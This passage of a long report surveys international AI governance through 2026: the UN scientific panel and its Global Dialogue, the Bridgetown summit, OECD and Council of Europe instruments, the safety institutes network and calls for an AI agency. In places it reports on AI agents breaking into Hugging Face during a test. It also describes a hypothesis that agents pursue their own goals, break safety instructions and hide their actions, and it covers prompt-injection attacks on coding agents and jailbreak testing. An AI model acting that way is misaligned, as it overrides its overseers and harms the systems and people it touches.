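The proposed answer is to control the chips instead of the files. A thief would still need a lot of hardware to offer a large model to millions of people. Developers could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them. Neither measure helps with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the copies can't be recalled. Baker and colleagues also admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale. A small group with a stolen copy might need only a few servers, far fewer than inspectors would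 be looking for.

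## The United Nations: the scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

Governments are unlikely to let inspectors into their data centres before they agree on what makes a model dangerous. The UN has two standing mechanisms that could help them agree, though neither can bind a state or a company. One is a panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI every year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every government.

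### From an advisory body to a resolution

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024 and recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. World leaders committed to both later that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

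The Compact did not settle who would sit on the panel or what they could study. Spain and Costa Rica led negotiations on those details in New York from January 2025. The draft of 24 June added that the resolution covers only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Military and non-military AI are hard to separate in practice, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both armies and banks.

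The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted the text as Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. No state asked for a vote. The United States was willing to oppose a resolution alone, since that same day it cast the only vote against one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It did not openly oppose the AI panel until six months later.

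### Forty members and a divided vote

The secretary-general proposes a list of panel members, which must balance gender and region, and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people applied. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

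The scientific panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and African countries have eight in total. As at the ITU, the members are spread across countries very differently from the AI industry.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American representative calling the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will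 decide economic and strategic competition.

Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Its representative regretted the vote and said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the panel's Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

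The American objection is weak as a description of the panel, which has a scientific rather than regulatory role (UN News, 2026) and no power to stifle anything. The objection makes more sense as a prediction that a scientific panel will lead to pressure for rules. That prediction was plausible, since Guterres asked for a framework with independent oversight nine months later. But a government that expects such pressure could also use the panel to argue that the evidence does not justify new rules.

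### What the panel reported in July

The members first met in person in Madrid in April and published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after their appointment. Their main warning is that AI's abilities are improving faster than anyone can measure or govern them. For example, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

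Scores like these are less informative than they look because answers can leak, models can recognise tests, and a test on which several models score 95% can hardly show which is best. The panel adds that developers design most safety tests themselves and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

The report also covers who controls AI and whom it serves badly. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. More than 7,000 languages are in use worldwide, but models work well in only a few. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that a safety test in English would not have found.

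The panel reports that attackers tricked widely used AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. They did so by hiding instructions in material the agents read. The panel also says there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow their instructions, and that some already fail to follow them.

The panel draws no clear conclusion about AI's effect on jobs because the evidence conflicts. One study found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect. The panel also cannot say whether time saved on individual tasks will lead to faster economic growth, or how far AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic.

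The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that few include a way to measure whether they work. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 also lacks one.

The members affirm "broad" agreement with the report but do not have to endorse every point. The report does not identify who disagreed or about what, so a reader can't tell how many members doubted a finding. In February the United Kingdom had asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

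The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but the July report doesn't always keep to this. It says companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and frontier developers. Governments that already suspect the UN of overreach will notice that one of its own panels is recommending a larger role for it.

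### A brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The panel can publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September, about two months after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would largely fix the problem if neglect were the only cause, but if the second explanation is right, a more capable agent might understand the new safeguards and plan around them.

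Bengio said a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were taking a test, but Hugging Face's systems were real. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns against treating uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control.

### How the panel differs from the International AI Safety Report

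Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in 2023 around its summit at Bletchley Park. When the first version appeared in 2024, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said it would inform talks at the next summit, in Seoul, as reported in The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*.

The Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. The UN panel has to assess benefits as well as risks, and its July report also covers farming, schools, jobs, culture and human rights. At fewer than 50 pages, that report has much less room for any one technical question. For several of its points on safety, it simply cites the Safety Report.

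The best reason to have both the panel and the Safety Report, despite their overlap, is that they have different authority. Bengio and his team wrote the Safety Report with advice from experts nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations, while all UN members could vote on the panel. A minister in Senegal may find it easier to rely on a report from a panel that her own government helped to create, even if the findings are similar. The panel's evidence on African languages is also more useful to her than another test in English.

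### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments met for the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Companies, researchers and campaign groups also took part. The UN had received about 1,500 written submissions beforehand. The planned themes included safety, the social and economic effects of AI, and the gap between countries with computing power and skills and those without.

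Participants wanted different things. China had asked the panel in February to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries obtain equipment, training and expertise) as a "core issue". Iran also wanted more attention to developing countries. In his opening speech in Geneva, Guterres put safety first among four priorities and argued that common methods for testing systems and assigning responsibility would make safety "travel" with the technology. 5Rights, a children's rights group, wanted developers to show before release that systems likely to affect children are safe.

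These aims can conflict. A country with no AI industry may want powerful models quickly and cheaply, while safety campaigners may want their release delayed until someone has tested them. Open-weight models make the conflict worse because a local developer can adapt them to her own language but can also remove their safeguards.

The Dialogue produced few concrete results. Guterres used it to announce an AI Child Safety Pledge, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*. The resolution asks the co-chairs to summarize the discussion, so governments did not have to agree on a text. This avoided arguments over wording, but it also meant that no government made a commitment.

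Attendance was the Dialogue's clearest success. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries attending had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. He presumably meant discussions outside the UN, since every UN member could join the talks on the Compact. The number is close to a 2025 UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had no part in the main international efforts to govern AI.

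According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report is meant to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That gives the members about ten months between reports. Governments will have a better chance to agree on a text when the General Assembly reviews the Compact, which it is due to do in its session starting in September 2027.

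### The Bridgetown summit and the one-year request

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers, AI executives, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They planned no negotiated outcome and left military AI off the agenda, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

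In his speech at the summit, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The Call to Action he presented at the close set no deadline and asked states only "to begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

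Noroeste lists what Guterres wants in the framework:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to apply all this

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Most of the list would suit a voluntary document, but independent oversight would not, because if the framework has no legal force, an evaluator can examine a frontier model only if its developer agrees or a national law requires it.

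Barbados, the summit's host, lacks the European Commission's leverage over AI companies. An interviewer asked its prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and wanted such terms to be a condition of sale. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a frontier developer could leave that market at almost no cost.

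Small states would have more leverage if they set the same conditions together, or joined larger markets that did. In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly proposed that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Norway and Finland have also gathered support for an appeal to control frontier models.

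Practical help may be easier to agree on than oversight. Gill said high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The UN supports a network of 27 AI training and research centres, and Guterres has proposed a fund to expand this work, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). For the summit, the panel published a brief on testing models in local languages. A national team that can run these tests would protect people even if governments never agree on a framework.

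Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline. He said he would advise his successor to prioritise AI. A report carried by Head Topics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, was more sceptical, calling international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

### What the climate panel's record suggests

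People usually compare the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also assesses research and has no power over governments.

| | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly, 2025 | British government, 2023 | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Subject | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
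| Who decides the text | The 40 members | The chair and writing team | Scientists write; governments approve the summary line by line |
| Timing | Every year, plus briefs | Every year, plus updates | Full assessment every five to seven years, plus special reports |

The IPCC has influenced policy. Its first report, in 1990, helped governments negotiate the UN climate convention of 1992. In 2018 it reported on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The British government then asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in 2019 the United Kingdom committed in law to net-zero emissions by 2050.

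But annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, though nobody can measure by how much. A scientific panel can persuade governments that a problem exists, but those governments may still decide that solving it costs too much.

Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC slow, and governments can use it to weaken the wording. It also makes the result harder for them to disown later, although in December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary. The AI panel does not need this approval, so it could respond to the Hugging Face incident within months. But no government has accepted its findings, so a government that dislikes them can ignore them without contradicting itself.

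The bigger difference is that the IPCC informs annual climate conferences where governments negotiate binding agreements, including the Paris Agreement of 2015, while the AI panel informs the Global Dialogue, where governments exchange views but do not negotiate. The AI panel could therefore write a better report than the IPCC and still have less effect.

The AI panel's evidence is also harder to obtain than evidence about the climate. Climate scientists can measure temperatures without an oil company's permission, but the panel assesses existing research, and companies hold much of the important information about frontier models and do not have to share it.

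The panel may have more influence on governments that lack their own experts than on Washington or Beijing. An official drafting an AI law in a small country could use the panel's definition of loss of control, a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". If several countries used the same definition, a developer could report an incident to all of them in the same way. By early December 2026 no government appeared to have changed its law because of the panel, but five months is too short to expect that.

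Before its next report, the panel could ask frontier developers for their records of incidents and safety tests. It could not force developers to provide them, but before governments meet in New York in May, it could publish the names of those that refused.

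## The OECD, the Council of Europe and the network of AI safety institutes

The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva was open to every government but produced no new commitments. Smaller groups of states have produced more definite results, though most countries had no say in any of them. These results include a definition of AI that is now part of EU law, a treaty, and tests that several governments ran on the same model.

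### The OECD's principles

In May 2018 an OECD committee agreed to set up an expert group on AI. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society took part, and the group met four times. Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019, about a year after the work began. It sets out five principles:

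- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Those who build and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
- People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its output.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
- Those who build and run them should be accountable for how they work.

A second part advises governments to fund research, prepare workers for changes in their jobs and cooperate with each other.

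Few governments would object to any of this, which helps explain why agreement came quickly. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. But the OECD's principles leave the difficult choices open. Under them, an applicant rejected by recruitment software should get enough information to challenge the result, but the OECD does not specify how much, or how soon.

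A more concrete revision in May 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. That sentence was in place when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two years later, but it gave no authority any new power to act.

### One definition in several texts

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect than its principles. The OECD's digital policy committee approved a new version of the definition on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it 23 days later. By contrast, SC 42's amendment adding generative AI to its terminology standard was still unpublished in June 2026.

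The Council of Europe used the new wording in its AI convention, and the EU used it with small changes in the AI Act. The table compares the main phrases. The Act's text comes from the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, since 2023 | Council of Europe, 2024 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
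| Method | Not specified | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "may influence physical or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
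| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |

The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system covered only objectives that people had defined. The current definition also covers implicit objectives, such as those a system acquires from its training data. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, which makes it clear that chatbots and image generators count as AI systems.

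The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) contrasts AI with simpler programs that only follow rules written by people. A program that a manager has told to reject anyone with a career gap of more than a year is probably not AI, but one that learns from past hiring decisions to mark such people down is. Applicants rejected by either program suffer the same harm, but AI law protects only those rejected by the second.

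The EU made autonomy part of its definition of an AI system, whereas the OECD only notes that systems differ in autonomy. A company could argue that a program with no autonomy falls outside the AI Act, though "varying levels" of autonomy can include very low ones.

With a shared definition, a company does not have to work out whether its product counts as AI in Brussels but not in Oslo, though its duties in the two places may still differ.

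The OECD's small membership let it change the definition quickly, and the EU then made the definition binding, which an OECD recommendation is not. But most of the world's governments, including those of China and India, had no vote on it.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies then chaired by Japan, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code has 11 actions, such as assessing a model's risks before release and sharing information about incidents. A company could endorse the code without showing that it had taken any of these actions. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that the G7 therefore asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code.

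The OECD tried out a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* (2025), and launched it on 7 February 2025. The questions follow the code's 11 actions. In the first version, companies described how they:

- identify and assess risks
- reduce those risks and protect their systems
- publish information about their models
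- organise responsibility and respond to incidents
- label content made with AI
- invest in safety research
- use AI for wider public benefit

The OECD publishes the answers in full, so outsiders can read them, unlike the safety reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that committed at the launch to taking part, seven Japanese and six American. Neither Meta nor xAI is on the list. In April 2025 the OECD published reports from 19 organisations, which it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The first round eventually produced 25, and the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

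The OECD analysed the answers in September 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu had all reported. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the main finding was that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems. The OECD also found that large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices than others, and that few organisations apart from some large ones used tools such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content.

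According to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants said the exercise helped them internally. This is plausible, because a company that has to explain how it handles incidents may discover that two departments have different procedures. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also consider it useful for companies to document their practices, and describe the framework as broadly flexible.

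That flexibility makes companies harder to compare, although comparison was one of the framework's aims. Suppose two developers both write that they test models for hacking ability before release. One tests for two days and the other for two months, and only the second delays a release if the results are bad. Both answers are true, but a reader cannot tell from them which developer is more careful. The OECD does not certify the companies, and it says that taking part does not count as compliance with other frameworks.

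The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework on 2 June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public in July, so both companies had time to explain in their reports what had gone wrong. Their willingness to do so would be a better test of the framework than the number of participating companies.

### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

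The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) reports that the negotiations lasted about two years. The organisation's 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry joined as observers. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

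It places duties on states, which must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Suppose a city's benefits office uses AI to decide which claimants to investigate for fraud, and the system keeps selecting people who have recently moved house. The Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the treaty text, shows what the state would have to provide for:

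1. Someone assesses the risks to claimants' rights, documents them and continues to monitor them. Where appropriate, the system must also go through testing before its first use.
2. A claimant can get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced.
3. She can complain to a competent authority.
4. An independent body with adequate powers and resources oversees compliance.

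The state must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. Within two years of joining, it must report its actions to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined. The Conference can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot fine a state. States are expected to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

Many of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state may rely on laws it already has. The Explanatory Report also says that the treaty creates no new human rights. The claimant might notice no difference in a country with strong laws on privacy and discrimination, but she would gain more in a country where nobody can currently tell her why the office selected her.

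### How far companies and security agencies are covered

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf, such as a supplier of software to a benefits office. For other private companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. The Council of Europe accepts that these may include voluntary measures.

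Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, although the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Ukraine chose other measures. Once the treaty binds both countries, Norway will have to give job applicants a way to contest rejections by a private employer's software, while Ukraine could perhaps rely on a voluntary code for employers.

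The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. This is a serious gap, because companies develop most frontier models. But fewer states, particularly outside Europe, would probably have signed a treaty that required all of them to regulate companies.

States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. The Explanatory Report limits the security exemption to activities that serve to protect national security. Ordinary police work remains covered, so the convention would apply if police used facial recognition to find a burglar, but not necessarily if an intelligence service used the same system to follow a suspected spy. Governments initially decide what counts as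 national security. Other human rights law still applies, and people in Council of Europe member states can ultimately take a case to the European Court of Human Rights.

Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escaped from a test and copied people's private messages would therefore probably not be exempt. The AI Act is less clear about such escapes.

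### Many signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty was not in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state.

The Council of Europe's claim of signatures from "all G7 members" relies on the EU's signature to cover France, Germany and Italy, since none of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. The three ratifications required from member states will therefore probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Albania was the latest, in June 2026.

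After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the treaty then enters into force on the first day of the next month. If four more states had ratified on 15 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

The delay has ordinary causes, such as parliamentary votes and checks of national law, but it may also suit governments. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government that signs can say it supports a binding treaty on AI without yet having to change its laws or answer to the Conference of the Parties. Until it decides whether to ratify, it is legally bound only not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

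American ratification looks unlikely. The United States signed under President Biden, and President Trump's government opposes international rules on AI.

The limited group of negotiators finished a treaty in about two years, which is quick for an agreement of this kind, but most of the time saved has been lost while governments wait to ratify it. Countries outside the Council of Europe that did not take part in the talks, such as India and Brazil, can join only after the treaty is in force and only if every party agrees to invite them.

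### How the institutes' network began

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and other governments followed. The institutes mostly employ technical staff, who can run tests without waiting for a treaty. Governments agreed to connect the institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November.

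The members of the network of AI safety institutes are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. China and India are not members.

The institutes began testing together at once. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They looked at its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a given text. In its summary of the exercise, the American government warned that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently, such as storing its weights with less precision.

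Suppose two laboratories ask a model the same 1,000 questions and get identical answers, 800 of them correct. One laboratory accepts correct answers in any form and reports a score of 80%. The other uses software that accepts only a single letter, so it rejects 50 correct answers written as full sentences and reports 75%. A regulator who saw only the scores might think the second laboratory had tested a worse model.

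### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, led by Singapore's institute for the Paris summit in February 2025, tested whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. Vij and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which names every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

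The institutes tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the automated grader also varied, which makes the first result harder to interpret. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Telugu. If the grader catches 90% of the unsafe answers in English but only half in Telugu, it reports rates of 9% and 5%, and the model wrongly appears safer in Telugu.

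Using human graders did not fully solve the problem, because graders in different countries can disagree about what is harmful. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for human graders, more thorough checks of automated ones, and translations that fit the local culture. For example, a prompt about a type of fraud common in Singapore may make little sense in Kenya, even in perfect Kiswahili.

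A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models.

These exercises mainly help institutes see where their methods differ. They are weaker evidence about whether frontier models are safe. The first two used open-weight models, which any laboratory could download, while many of the most capable models can be examined closely only if their developers agree.

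### The network in late 2026

The network has dropped "safety" from its name. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

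The new name fits the members' earlier work, since their joint exercises were largely about methods. It also avoids a word that the American government associates with regulation. The drawback is that members can agree on how to measure a danger without discussing how much of it is acceptable.

The United States has remained a member and hosted the San Diego meeting. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), said in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. It also noted that the preliminary San Diego agreement reflected much of CAISI's work. The US government thus seems willing to cooperate on measurement while it opposes the UN's work on governance.

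In July 2026 the network published a best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to define a test's purpose and choose suitable tests. The members took about seven months to go from preliminary agreement to publication, whereas SC 42 usually takes about three years. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) still listed the same ten members.

The network reached agreement quickly partly because it did not have to satisfy 49 national bodies or win a formal vote. The resulting document has less authority than an ISO standard, and it does not legally bind developers or the network's members. It could have more influence if the members also proposed its methods in SC 42, which is still drafting its own texts on testing.

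The network cannot order a developer to provide a model or delay a release. Any access to models depends on agreements with the developer or on each member's laws. This limits what the network can do about incidents like those of July 2026, even though the companies involved are based in a member country.

China's absence is the largest gap in the network's reach. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, which the institutes can test without China's cooperation, but only after the models are public.

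## Proposals for a new international AI agency

In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards for frontier AI and make them verifiable. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal on 21 September, while heads of government were in New York for the UN General Assembly.

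### The appeal and its signatories

The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
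3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain "capability thresholds".

| Region | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, the European Commission |
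| Middle East and Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America and Oceania | Canada, Australia |

The frontier AI control call had 22 signatories, which some news reports counted as 22 states, but two signatories were Finnish and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

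The appeal is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also does not specify which capabilities would count as a threshold. The first request is addressed to companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory. The AI Act already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, so the German and Spanish leaders were asking for little that was new in their own countries. Most of the signatories outside the EU would probably need a new law to require testing.

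### Inside or outside the UN

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to A News. Stubb told Politico that both men personally preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN. DCNews, which relayed the interview, took this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre also hoped that the G7 and Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 would take up the subject, because both groups are more focused than the UN.

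The IAEA is only loosely part of the UN. It has its own treaty, budget and Board, but reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. An AI agency could have the same status. Willing states could also found one by treaty without waiting for the General Assembly, but it would start with fewer members and a weaker claim to represent all countries.

Neither leader asked companies to stop their research. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's announcement of the appeal, Støre says the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The appeal itself contains no such limit on the pace of development.

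### Who stayed out and what followed

None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at the launch, nor did India, Italy or Poland. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, and suggests that France may have wanted to lead its own initiative.

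France did so seven weeks later, on 9 November, when President Macron gathered governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, for his Paris call. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers promised to disclose known risks and to prepare ways of interrupting their models. They also agreed that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results should go in a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

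Stubb backed the Paris call, and three days later Britain and Norway published a Cabinet Office statement on cooperation that includes international governance. The two initiatives are therefore not really rivals. But the Paris call relies on promises from companies, whereas Stubb and Støre want an institution that could check them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which would be hard to combine with a single international inspectorate.

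### What the candidates for secretary-general said

Ivonne Baki, one of the eight candidates to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general, told AFP on 16 September that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Tonga nominated Baki, an Ecuadorian diplomat, according to Anadolu's *Who is Ivonne Baki, the Ecuadorian diplomat with Trump ties*. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that she also said the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future.

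The NPT, which Baki used as a comparison, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. An AI treaty on the same terms would let a few countries train the most capable models and forbid everyone else to do so. Few governments outside Washington and Beijing would accept that, and Baki did not say whether she was proposing it.

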